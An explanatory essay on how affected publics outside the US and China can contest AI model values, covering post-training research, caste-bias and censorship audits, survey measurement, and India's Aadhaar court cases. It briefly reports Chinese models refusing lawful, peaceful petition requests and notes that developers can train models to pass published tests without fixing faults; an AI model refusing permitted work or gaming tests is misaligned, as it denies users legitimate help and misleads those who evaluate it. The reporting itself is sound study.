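# How people outside the developer's country can contest the values built into AI models

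## Where a model's values come from and what it takes to change them

Large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions in ordinary language, and many of those questions have no neutral answer. A model may treat a border as settled or as disputed. It may give engineers one sort of surname and cleaners another. Model values are a model's stable tendencies in what it says, refuses, favours or treats as neutral. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the most capable models and decide how they behave by default. These companies are called developers. Most people who use the models, or are subject to someone else's use of them, live outside the developer's country and cannot vote there. These people are the affected public, and some of them have begun to contest model values through courts, governments and consultations.

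How much people outside the developer's country can change a value depends on where it enters the model. Values enter through the training text, post-training, the developer's written rules, each product's hidden instructions, and filters. All five affect how a model answers a question about caste, for example.

Caste is a hereditary hierarchy rooted in South Asia, with Brahmins traditionally at the top and Dalits, who have long suffered discrimination and violence, at the bottom. For the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), David Sathuluri gave Grok, Gemini and Claude the same prompts. When asked to name the most intelligent engineer in an office, every model gave a name with a dominant-caste surname, such as Amit Sharma. Another prompt asked who was doing manual scavenging, which is the clearing of human waste by hand and is illegal in India.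 Grok answered "Ramesh Valmiki", and Valmiki is a surname from communities that were forced into that work. No model refused or added a warning. Sathuluri reports single answers rather than rates, so the audit doesn't show how often this happens, but an October 2025 MIT Technology Review investigation had already found widespread caste bias in OpenAI's products.

### The text and the training

A model first learns by predicting the next word across a vast body of text, and it picks up whatever patterns the text contains. It can learn to associate the surname Sharma with a caste without anyone writing a rule. Text seldom states a person's caste, but surnames, home towns, colleges and occupations reveal it. Researchers were slow to look for caste bias because, as Seth, Choudhury and colleagues note in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, studies of bias have concentrated on identities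 that preoccupy the Global North, such as race and gender.

The developer chooses the training text, within the limits of what people have written. Changing it means retraining the model from the start. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites a 2024 forecast that training a prominent model would cost $1 billion by 2027. A complaint about surnames is very unlikely to prompt retraining by itself, so a correction to the training text has to wait for the next model. It then reaches every country at once, because users everywhere share the same parameters, the numbers that training sets.

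After this first stage the model can only continue a text. The developer then trains it towards chosen behaviour, which is called post-training and usually has two steps. The model first learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). It then learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better, or from scores on answers it has generated (preference training).

The example answers can change the views a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked small open models 550 contested questions at intervals during training and had another model classify each answer as support, neutral or oppose. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, most of it within the first tenth of the training. When they fine-tuned the same model on Alpaca,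 a set of machine-written tasks, it hardly became more neutral, and its probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15. Nobody had compiled either dataset to teach a view of immigration. Preference training on standard datasets afterwards shifted the models much less, because the better and worse answers in those datasets tend to express the same values, but training on pairs that differed sharply in values did shift them.

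In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer can train a slant back out of a model. They took US survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree, and varied the share of training examples that gave each group's majority answer from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. When most of the examples gave one group's answers, the models gave those answers even more often than the examples did, though the gap shrank when the models reasoned before answering.

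They then tried to undo the slant in eleven versions of a Llama model, some of which sided almost entirely with one party. A second round of fine-tuning on roughly balanced data could bring every version back to even. Direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on pairs of answers, barely moved the models when the new data were balanced. It reduced an extreme slant only when the opposing side had a clear majority in the data. Some training sequences that used scores could not restore balance from certain starting points with any mixture of data. Smaller models trained on a slanted model's answers also picked up the slant, even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. A local model built from a foreign one may therefore inherit its views as well as its skills.

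These were small models answering American multiple-choice questions, and the groups differed by party, education and religion, so the numbers will not apply to caste in a flagship model. Still, the finding suggests that a developer ordered to "retrain" a model could comply by adding perfectly balanced data at a late stage and change almost nothing. It would be safer for the order to specify how the model must behave afterwards.

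The developer's staff choose the data and method for post-training, which costs far less than the first stage of training and affects everyone who uses that version of the model. To change the model for users in only one country, the developer would have to make a second copy and train it separately. Some national versions, which are foreign models adapted for one country under an agreement with its government or a local company, are made this way. Outsiders can do the post-training themselves on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and modify.

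### The written rules

Some developers publish a behaviour document, a written statement of how their model should act. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is a constitution for Claude. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, to produce artificial training text and to rank answers. A model can learn such text well enough to reproduce it at length. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that in late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long account of its own values that appeared nowhere in its instructions. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the account came from training.

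Employees write these documents. According to Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's constitution*, Askell wrote most of the constitution, and people inside and outside Anthropic and several Claude models contributed. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone on the staff can propose a change and that a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. OpenAI also collects outside views, including through a survey, but outsiders do not approve anything.

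Editing the document that sets out a model's values takes little work, but getting the model to follow it takes much more. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do, and admits that training can teach behaviour that contradicts it. When a company edits its document, the change applies by default to users in every country. For example, Anthropic's 2023 constitution referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but its January 2026 replacement never uses the term "human rights". Shany regrets this omission in *In Claude We Trust?*, though the new text does cover some of the same ground, such as privacy and equal treatment.

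OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) leaves much about caste to the people who interpret it. It has a fairness rule, which no user can override, that forbids preference based on protected traits when the model helps someone make a decision. For example, a mathematical proof must get the same grade whether Mike or Maria submits it. The rule seems to cover caste if the names are instead Kamble, a Dalit surname, and Sharma. It is less clear whether it covers invented biographies. Sathuluri found that Gemini, a Google model not subject to OpenAI's rules, gave an entrepreneur called Sunita Kamble a sustainable packaging firm and one called Meena Sharma a venture-backed health-technology company.

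OpenAI instructs its models to present different perspectives on moral questions without taking a side, except on fundamental violations of human rights such as slavery, which they should call wrong. Under this rule, a model would presumably stay neutral on whether universities should reserve places for Dalits but reject a defence of untouchability. OpenAI's staff decide which issues count as exceptions.

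The clause on localisation matters most to affected publics. In ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI lets localisation override only "guidelines", the lowest grade of rule, which mostly governs style, "except as it relates to legal compliance". Users who ask for different behaviour in their country can therefore get minor adjustments, while a law can lead to larger changes. OpenAI also promises to be open about significant changes it makes because of local laws. It has since revised the document, and the August 2026 changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mainly concern teenagers, false premises and the limits of the model's abilities.

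### Hidden instructions and filters

Before a user types anything, a product usually gives the model instructions that the user does not see. The developer writes them for its own app, and a business that builds on the model writes them for its own product. These instructions take minutes to change and can differ between countries, so they are the easiest place to make a change for one country only.

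OpenAI uses affirmative action to illustrate how businesses can change a model's answers by adding instructions. When a user asks the model whether it believes in the policy, by default it declines to take a side and gives the arguments for both. If a business has instructed it to answer as an opponent of the policy, it says "No" and argues against it, and the user may not know why. An Indian tutoring app could similarly instruct the model to argue for or against caste quotas.

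Hidden instructions could also fix some of the problems Sathuluri found. When asked to polish an email from "a Dalit researcher", Gemini deleted the word "Dalit", which many people choose as a political identity. Adding a line that tells the model to keep such words might prevent this, but the next update might remove the line, and nobody outside the company would see the change. OpenAI has promised never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, and Anthropic has published its instructions for Claude Opus 4.5, but neither step reveals the hidden instructions that other businesses write.

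Filters are separate from the model and screen the text that goes into it or comes out. The hate category in OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* lists caste alongside race and religion. The tool is free, and the business that runs an app decides whether to block flagged text, send it for review or act against an account, according to OpenAI's *Moderation*. A business can apply a filter in just one country. But these filters look for hateful language, so they would not catch the answer "Amit Sharma", which contains none. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate objects that companies rely on filters and moderation to address a problem that comes from training.

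Easy, local changes to a model suit some disputes better than others. If two governments disagree about a border, a developer can give users in each country a different description, and both governments may be satisfied. This works less well for caste, because Dalits also live outside India. A correction made only in India does nothing for a Dalit job applicant in London or New Jersey whose prospective employer uses the same model.

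### Who should have a say

Nobody votes directly on these decisions, even in the developer's own country. Americans can elect the legislature that could regulate OpenAI, but Indians cannot, even though Sam Altman, its chief executive, has called India the company's second-largest market. Dissatisfied users can stop using a model, but a job applicant cannot opt out of the one a recruiter uses. *Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024) finds that most of Africa, Latin America and South and Southeast Asia is largely excluded from both the development and the governance of AI. According to an essay from Chatham House, the London policy institute, social media had already carried Silicon Valley's norms on speech and privacy around the world.

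People who object usually appeal to the all-affected principle. Warren's *The All Affected Interests Principle* (2017) states the intuition that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. The philosopher Robert Goodin gave the principle its best-known defence in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). A democracy cannot decide by vote who its voters are, because it would first have to know who may vote on that question. Countries use territory and nationality instead, and Goodin argued that these make sense only as rough stand-ins for shared interests.

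It is hard to decide who counts as affected. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) separates people whom a decision actually affects from those it probably or possibly affects. Including only those actually affected is circular, because who is affected depends on what is decided, and that depends on who took part. Goodin therefore included everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which comes close to giving everyone a vote on everything. A critique, *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, accepts this as the only coherent reading of the principle and concludes that the principle cannot draw boundaries between democratic units, which was its purpose.

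Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, offers a narrower test that counts only the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the authority and capacity to take. The test was designed for states, and applying it to companies requires further argument. But it fits the caste case well, because a developer with millions of Indian users and a published audit can foresee what its model will do with a Dalit surname. The test does not settle who speaks for those affected. Upper-caste Indians also have interests here, and a government that claims to speak for India may not represent Dalits.

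### Three routes and four questions

An affected public without a vote has three main routes: litigation, regulation and consultation. In litigation, people ask a court to order a developer or a government to do something or to stop. In regulation, a state sets rules, which developers often must follow to stay in its market. In consultation, people tell a developer what they want, but the developer still decides.

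Four questions allow a comparison between them:

- **Who can bring the claim?** A Dalit job applicant, a campaign group and a ministry may want different things from the same model, and a route open only to the ministry will serve the ministry's wishes.
- **Is the developer bound?** A court needs jurisdiction, the power to hear a case against that company. Whether local law covers what the company does abroad is a separate hurdle, and enforcement is another.
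- **What changes, and for whom?** A new filter in one country and a retrained model for the whole world can both pass for victory in a press release.
- **Can outsiders check that it lasts?** Claude wrote "As a Dalit physician" in one of Sathuluri's biographies and deleted the word from another, so a single good answer proves little. Developers also keep replacing their models, and each replacement needs fresh tests.

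Disputes over AI models are recent, but two older Indian disputes provide a longer record. The first was over Aadhaar, India's 12-digit identity number, which is linked to fingerprints and iris scans. The claimants' own government ran the system, Indian courts had jurisdiction, the Indian constitution applied, and voters could remove the government. Aadhaar therefore gives an idea of what litigation and campaigning can achieve when distance is no obstacle. It is an imperfect upper limit for disputes with foreign AI companies, because a government may defend its own identity system harder than a company defends a line of hidden instructions, and judges may defer more readily to a government.

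The Indian state and foreign companies fought over data localisation, a legal duty to store or process certain data inside a country. The dispute tests whether a country with a large market can bind firms whose owners, engineers and political protectors are abroad. It is weaker evidence of what ordinary users can achieve, because the state made the demands. An inspector can also establish where a server is far more easily than how a model tends to respond to a surname.

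## Measuring whose values a model reflects

One bad answer proves little, so anyone who complains about a model has to show a pattern. Some researchers ask a model survey questions and compare its answers with those of people in a particular country. Others give the model a task, such as rating a job applicant, and check whether changing a single detail, such as the surname, changes the result. Surveys can show which values a model's answers reflect in general, but task tests usually provide better evidence for a complaint.

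### Comparing a model's answers with a country's

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, set out the survey method at Anthropic. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions. Most come from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, and 353 come from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, work and politics. One question asks whether men make better business executives than women. The method has three steps:

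1. Put each question to the model and record the probability it gives to each option.
2. For each country, work out the share of respondents who chose each option.
3. Score how similar the two spreads of answers are on each question, and average the scores.

For a model m, a country c and n questions, the similarity is

S(m, c) = (1/n) × Σ [1 − D(Pₘ, P꜀)]

where Pₘ and P꜀ are the two spreads of answers to a question and D is the Jensen–Shannon distance between them. This distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each spread with M, the average of the two:

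divergence(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

Identical spreads score 1, and spreads that share no option score 0.

Suppose 70% of a country agrees with a statement and 30% disagrees, while the model splits 30/70. The average of the two distributions is 50/50, and the divergence is 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.5), or about 0.119. Its square root is 0.345, and the similarity is one minus that, or 0.66. Leaving out the square root would give 0.88, and keeping it but using natural logarithms would give 0.71, so scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same formula.

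A model can score low even when it agrees with most people in a country. A model that agreed with the statement every time would match the country's majority but score only 0.59, less than the model that sided with the minority. The formula gives a lower score when a model's answers are more uniform than a population's, as they often are. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, Anthropic's model gave the economy a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it in the surveys.

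Overall, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its answers moved closer to those of Russians when it was asked how a Russian would answer, but not when it was just asked in Russian. Asking how a Russian would answer sometimes produced a caricature, however. For example, the model gave a 74% probability to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which about 31% of Russians hold.

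### Cultural values in newer models

Researchers often plot the results on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which uses ten World Values Survey indicators to place each society on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values (*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, 2026). In 2024, Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models on the map, and all five landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). Naming a country in the prompt brought the later versions closer to that country's values for 71–81% of countries. But *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' depictions of different countries clustered near the middle of almost every scale it used.

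*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compares how GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model Qwen3 answered 101 World Values Survey questions with how people in 13 countries answered them. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the greatest possible difference), the models' ordinary answers in English differed from the human ones by 0.31 to 0.37. Qwen3's answers were about as far from the human ones as Claude's, so a model from outside the West is not automatically closer to the rest of the world. Translating the questions moved three of the four models' answers slightly further away.

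Telling GPT-5.4 which country the user came from narrowed the gap by only 0.007. Asking it to predict how someone from that country would answer narrowed it by 0.073, with the largest improvement for Jordan. GPT-5.4 can therefore predict Jordanian opinion to some extent, but its answers change little when it is told that the user is Jordanian. That may be appropriate, because a Jordanian woman who asks about women's rights may not want her country's average opinion.

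*Clash of Languages* (2026) tested 16 languages on 14 political topics and found that even the position models treat as neutral shifts with the language of the prompt. No language leaned the same way on every topic. A developer that has checked its model's neutrality only in English therefore knows little about how neutral the model is in other languages.

### Caste

Studies of caste test what a model associates with a group and how it treats members of that group. A model can do badly on the first and well on the second. The MIT Technology Review investigation tested associations, with help from Jay Chooi, a Harvard undergraduate. According to La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *India, ChatGPT perpetua i pregiudizi di casta*, GPT-5 chose the stereotype in about three-quarters of 105 sentences, linking "dirty" to Dalits and "educated" to Brahmins. The investigation also described an academic whose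 Dalit surname, Singha, ChatGPT changed to Sharma while polishing a fellowship application.

In *Sima AIunty*, Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested how caste affects the way models judge marriage matches. They took real profiles from Shaadi.com, an Indian matrimonial site, varied the caste and income, and had five families of models, including the Indian BharatGPT, rate each match out of ten. Matches within a caste scored up to about 30% higher on average than matches between castes. Ratings fell as the castes got further apart in the hierarchy, and Dalits received an extra penalty.

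The models had to answer as a bride or groom of a stated caste, and in a 2012 survey only about 5% of Indian marriages crossed caste lines. The ratings may therefore predict other people's prejudice fairly well, but a matchmaking app that used them to rank profiles would still enforce that prejudice.

Two teams at the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore reached different results on caste bias in hiring. Zaveri and Shah (2025), in *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models*, ran five studies covering a wide range of occupations and all of India's districts, and found, among other biases, that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, used 210 résumés for 14 jobs, changing the names but not the qualifications. They found little or no bias by caste-linked surname in any of four models. But when a model compared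 two résumés, their order significantly affected which one it chose.

The models may have improved between the two studies, or detailed qualifications may outweigh the effect of a surname. Either way, a rejected applicant who relied on the first study in court would have to explain why the second found something different.

### Political censorship in Chinese models

The evidence on censorship is stronger. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that Chinese censors had suppressed. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. No model from outside China refused more than 3%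 of the time. Some answers were false, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

Pan and Xu also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions and found a much smaller gap. This counts against the explanation that Chinese models are simply weaker or more cautious. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only one of the four released before China's 2023 rules on generative AI took effect. That fits the view that regulation caused the refusals, but one early model isn't enough to establish it.

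In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test on newer models. They wrote lawful, peaceful requests, such as one for help with a petition, and changed only the city names and the word for the government. DeepSeek, Doubao, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 together refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 29% of those set in an invented place. The models refused to help with organising people more often than with expressing an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government.

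The four American models also refused 23% of requests about China and none about the foreign democracy. American models can pick up a slant from Chinese text too. Osmonbekov (*‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, 2026) reported that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

Counting only refusals can miss many cases in which a model deflects a request, for example by sending the user to official channels. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the Chinese models deflected 23% of the political requests, compared with 2% in English. The results also depend on which questions are used. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used Wikipedia material on a broad range of subjects and recorded a refusal rate of 2.5% for DeepSeek in English and 3.9% for GPT-4.1,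 which makes the Chinese model look more open on that test.

### Do the answers hold still?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that much of this research measures the effects of test design rather than the models' values. They put 180 survey questions to five leading models, then reversed the order of the options or asked for a number instead of the full text of the answer. These changes do not affect the meaning, but they often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). One questionnaire is therefore not enough to show that a model has "American values".

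Khan and colleagues also revisited a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. When they made GPT-4o choose between countries, its choices showed a ranking. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. A campaigner and a company lawyer could therefore truthfully report conflicting results by choosing different formats.

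One reply is to test what models do. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to models. The two can differ widely. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which the median correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its responses to open-ended situations was 0.04, which is close to zero. Models' accounts of their own behaviour are also unreliable. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that a model's account of itself predicted its behaviour less well (a correlation of 0.24) than other models' accounts of themselves did (0.35).

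GYROval gives models practical dilemmas in which both courses of action are defensible. Across 20 models, scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale when the role, topic or language changed, but the models stayed in much the same order. The results can therefore support a claim that one model is more secular than another, but they are weak evidence of how secular either one is.

The objection also applies to realistic tasks. When Khan and colleagues had models compare job applicants' cover letters, the results for several cultural traits changed markedly if the models were asked for reasons before giving a rating. The best protection is to keep the wording and format the same for the groups being compared. The petition test did this for Shanghai and Atlanta, so the format alone cannot explain the gap of 62 percentage points. A caste test that changes only the surname has the same advantage,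 if the researchers repeat it in several formats and swap the order of the candidates.

### Tests written by outsiders

Most of these tests come from universities and developers. OpenAI's test of political bias uses prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, some in charged language. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that the charged prompts produced the most bias. But OpenAI chose the topics and the definition of bias, and a Dalit organisation might have chosen different ones.

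Weval lets such an organisation write its own test. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* describes it as a free and open platform for people with local or professional knowledge, such as doctors and teachers. According to the project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals*, each test, called a blueprint, contains prompts, a rubric for judging the answers and a procedure for validating the test, and Weval combines the results into leaderboards. A blueprint on caste could ask models to polish an email from "a Dalit researcher" and mark down any model that deletes the word "Dalit".

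Before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, the Collective Intelligence Project worked with Factum and grassroots civil society groups to test models on practical questions about civic life. According to the project's *Democracy and AI*, most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt supplied the local context. An opinion survey would not have caught this problem. Another group, SimPPL, used Weval to test models on reproductive and maternal health in India.

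Open tests also have weaknesses. Whoever writes the rubric decides what counts as a good answer, so an upper-caste association could write one that favors its own values. A developer can also train its model to pass a published test without fixing the underlying fault, so testers need to keep some prompts private.

### What a complainant can prove

A good paired test can show a court that a model treated two otherwise identical people differently on a given date and with given instructions, but not that a particular applicant lost a job for that reason. To show that, the applicant would also need the employer's records. Roy and colleagues treat a hiring tool as a system that includes the employer's prompts and screening rules, which applicants normally don't see. Indian researchers who counted people excluded from benefits by Aadhaar had an easier task, because they could find the people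 and establish what each had lost.

A regulator can repeat a test on each new version of a model, and the results can differ a lot. In the Wikipedia-based monitoring, GPT-5's refusal rate was 1.2%, less than a third of GPT-4.1's. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their method before running the test, so that neither side can choose a convenient format afterwards. A regulator could require the same of developers.

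Outside tests seldom show where a fault comes from. Liu and colleagues could not tell whether the refusals came from the models' parameters or from filters around them. The difference matters most for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it also gets any restriction in its parameters. The developer can usually find out the source, so a regulator needs access to the developer's records or staff to choose the right remedy.

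Developers can try to fix a repeatable failure, but they can't tell from a similarity score what the model's values ought to be. Durmus and colleagues don't claim that a model should match any country's average opinion. A model that matched the average in India might well favour marriage within a caste. A government could cite a low similarity score to demand a model that agrees with the majority, and a Dalit user might have good reason to oppose that demand.

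## The court cases against Aadhaar

Opponents of Aadhaar had good evidence but needed someone who could act on it, so they turned to India's Supreme Court, where they spent almost six years. In September 2018 they won limits on how companies, banks and phone networks could use the number, but the court let the government keep requiring it for welfare and tax. The government began to undo those limits, their main victory, within six months.

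### Who sued

India's government created the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, by executive notification in January 2009. Enrolment began in September 2010, but Parliament passed no law on the scheme until 2016. In the majority judgment in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) and Another Versus Union of India and Others* (2018), Justice A.K. Sikri traces the case to a petition that K.S. Puttaswamy, a retired high court judge, and Pravesh Khanna filed in 2012. They argued that Article 21 of the constitution, which protects life and personal liberty, includes a right to privacy and that Aadhaar violated it.

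Puttaswamy did not have to prove that Aadhaar had injured him. Article 32 lets people take a breach of fundamental rights straight to the Supreme Court, and Indian judges have long allowed public-spirited people to sue on behalf of others. Many did so over Aadhaar, including S.G. Vombatkere, a retired army general, who filed a petition with Bezwada Wilson, a campaigner against manual scavenging. The activist Aruna Roy joined in 2013. The Supreme Court also took over petitions from the high courts in Madras and Bombay, according to a written answer ministers gave to the Parliament of India.

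By the end there were 31 cases. In his concurring opinion, Justice Ashok Bhushan counted 16 direct challenges, seven cases from other courts and one appeal by UIDAI. The remaining seven accused officials of contempt for disobeying the court's earlier orders.

### The interim orders

Those earlier orders were interim relief, meaning temporary orders that a court makes before it decides a case. On 23 September 2013, two judges of the Supreme Court of India directed that "no person should suffer for not getting" an Aadhaar card, even if some authority had made the card compulsory.

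Within weeks, the government asked the court to suspend this order, but the judges refused. According to Antony's *Apex court turns down AG's plea seeking stay on Aadhaar order*, the Attorney General had wanted to stop supplying subsidised cooking gas to people without the number, and had warned of "serious consequences" if the order stood.

The Supreme Court issued a stronger order in March 2014, in an appeal brought by UIDAI itself. The Bombay High Court had told the agency to hand over biometric information in a criminal case, and the agency objected that the information was confidential. The Supreme Court barred UIDAI from giving anyone's biometrics to another agency without that person's written consent. It also told all authorities to rewrite any form that made the Aadhaar number compulsory.

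A year later, officials were still demanding Aadhaar. Business Standard reported in March 2015 that one petitioner's lawyer had told the court that people needed it to register leases and marriages. The three judges declined to examine specific instances and punished nobody, but said they expected the central and state governments to obey the 2013 order.

In August 2015 the court issued a more detailed order. The government had to advertise on radio, on television and in print that Aadhaar was not compulsory. Officials could use the number only for subsidised food, kerosene and cooking gas, and could not make it a condition of any benefit. In October, five judges extended the permitted uses to the rural job guarantee, pensions, basic bank accounts and the employees' provident fund, but repeated that the scheme was "purely voluntary". This made the orders harder to enforce, because a pension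 office could now lawfully ask for the number but not insist on it.

Parliament then passed the Aadhaar Act in March 2016. Section 7 allows the government to require an Aadhaar number for benefits paid from central funds. The court still suspended an Aadhaar requirement for three scholarship schemes that September, but the government kept adding others. BloombergQuint's *Aadhaar* (2017) found that the government relied on Aadhaar in more than 25 central welfare schemes, including nutrition, housing and disability benefits.

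The government argued that the Act had overtaken the orders. The new Attorney General, K.K. Venugopal, said the judges had issued them when no legislation existed, as the Supreme Court of India (2017) recorded in an order that December. Two judges had drawn a similar distinction in June 2017, when they upheld a law linking Aadhaar to tax numbers and said the interim orders concerned an executive scheme, not a statute. A commentary in The Wire objected that the government could now escape the orders by writing Aadhaar into any statute it liked.

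In 2018 the majority found that the government had not breached the interim orders and closed the contempt cases. Justice D.Y. Chandrachud's dissent in *Justice K S Puttaswamy (Retd) Versus Union of India* (2018) accused the government of "brazen disregard". He accepted that Parliament can change the law on which a judgment rests. But the Aadhaar Act contained no clause overriding the orders, and the constitutional challenge was still pending, so he argued that the government should have asked the court to vary them. Chandrachud's argument is stronger than the majority's. The Act also cannot explain why marriage registries demanded Aadhaar in 2015, because it was not passed until 2016.

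None of these orders stopped enrolment. On the scheme's first anniversary in September 2011, the government announced that 100 million people had enrolled and that it had issued more than 37.5 million numbers. World Privacy Forum's *India's Supreme Court issues interim orders in national biometric ID card case* put the number issued by August 2015 at more than 800 million. By the 2018 judgment, almost 1.1 billion people had enrolled, nearly 300 million of them after the court told the government to advertise that enrolment was voluntary.

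### Privacy becomes a right

The case took so long partly because the government denied that Indians had a constitutional right to privacy. It relied on a 1954 decision, *M.P. Sharma*, in which eight judges had found no such right. Smaller benches had since treated privacy as part of Article 21, but the government argued that they had no power to contradict a larger one. In August 2015 three judges referred the question to a larger bench. It went to five judges and then to nine, enough to overrule *M.P. Sharma*.

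All nine judges ruled on 24 August 2017 that privacy is a fundamental right. They also set a test for any state action that intrudes on it, which The Wire published in full. It has three parts:

1. **Legality.** A law must authorise the intrusion.
2. **Need.** The law must serve a legitimate aim of the state.
3. **Proportionality.** There must be a rational connection between the aim and the means.

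The first part is the easiest to apply. A ministry that demands fingerprints by circular fails it, however good its reasons are. The third part is vaguer, and the nine judges did not settle how strict it should be. In 2018 the majority asked whether the Aadhaar Act was "just, fair and reasonable" and rejected strict scrutiny, a tougher standard that would have required the government to justify much more. It did, however, break proportionality into four stages. Manupatra's *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy and Ors. vs. Union of India (UOI) and Ors*, a digest of the case, lists them:

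- The measure has a legitimate goal.
- It is a suitable way of reaching that goal.
- It is necessary, because no less intrusive measure would achieve the same thing.
- The gain outweighs the harm to the right.

The privacy ruling came nearly five years after the first petition and did not decide whether Aadhaar was lawful. But it was a lasting gain, even for people with no stake in identity cards. A year later, for example, the Supreme Court relied on the ruling when it decriminalised gay sex.

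### The 2018 judgment

Five judges heard the challenge to Aadhaar itself over 38 days, spread across four and a half months, according to The Wire's *Supreme Court to Pronounce Verdict in Aadhaar Case on Wednesday*. They gave judgment on 26 September 2018. Sikri wrote for himself and two others, Bhushan largely agreed, and Chandrachud dissented. The majority treated each use of the number separately:

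| Use of Aadhaar | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare benefits (Section 7) | Allowed | Helps benefits reach the right people at a small cost to privacy |
| Income tax | Allowed | Removes duplicate tax numbers |
| Private companies (Section 57) | Struck down | A contract is not a law, and companies could exploit the data |
| Bank accounts | Struck down | Blocking an account that its owner has not linked is disproportionate |
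| Mobile phones | Struck down | No law supported the ministry's circular |
| School admission and national exams | Not compulsory | These are not welfare benefits under Section 7 |

The majority also let UIDAI keep records of identity checks for only six months, instead of five years. It struck down a section that let officials disclose data for national security, but invited Parliament to replace it with one that involved a judge. Children could enrol only with a parent's consent and could leave the scheme when they became adults.

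The welfare ruling affected the most people, and it depended on whether Aadhaar was necessary and whether its benefits outweighed its harms. Sikri accepted the government's argument that fraud and corruption had kept benefits from the poor and that no system less intrusive than Aadhaar would stop this. He then weighed a person's right to privacy against the same person's right to food, shelter and work. UIDAI had claimed that its biometric checks were 99.76% accurate, and Sikri suggested that abandoning Aadhaar would therefore exclude the 99.76% for whom it worked.

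That argument assumes the poor could get their benefits only through Aadhaar. It was stronger in 2018 than it would have been in 2012, because the government had spent those years moving benefits onto the system. If the error rate held for everyone enrolled, about 2.6 million people would still fail. The majority called the exclusion of some people "unproven", although campaigners had evidence of it. It directed that nobody entitled to a benefit should lose it because a fingerprint failed, and recorded the Attorney General's promise of the same.

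The majority applied the same test to banks and phones and reached the opposite result. It held that the misuse of SIM cards by a few criminals could not justify taking biometrics from every subscriber. The bank rule would have locked people out of accounts they already had. People with no bank account or phone gained little from either ruling, and anyone who relied on subsidised grain still had to enrol.

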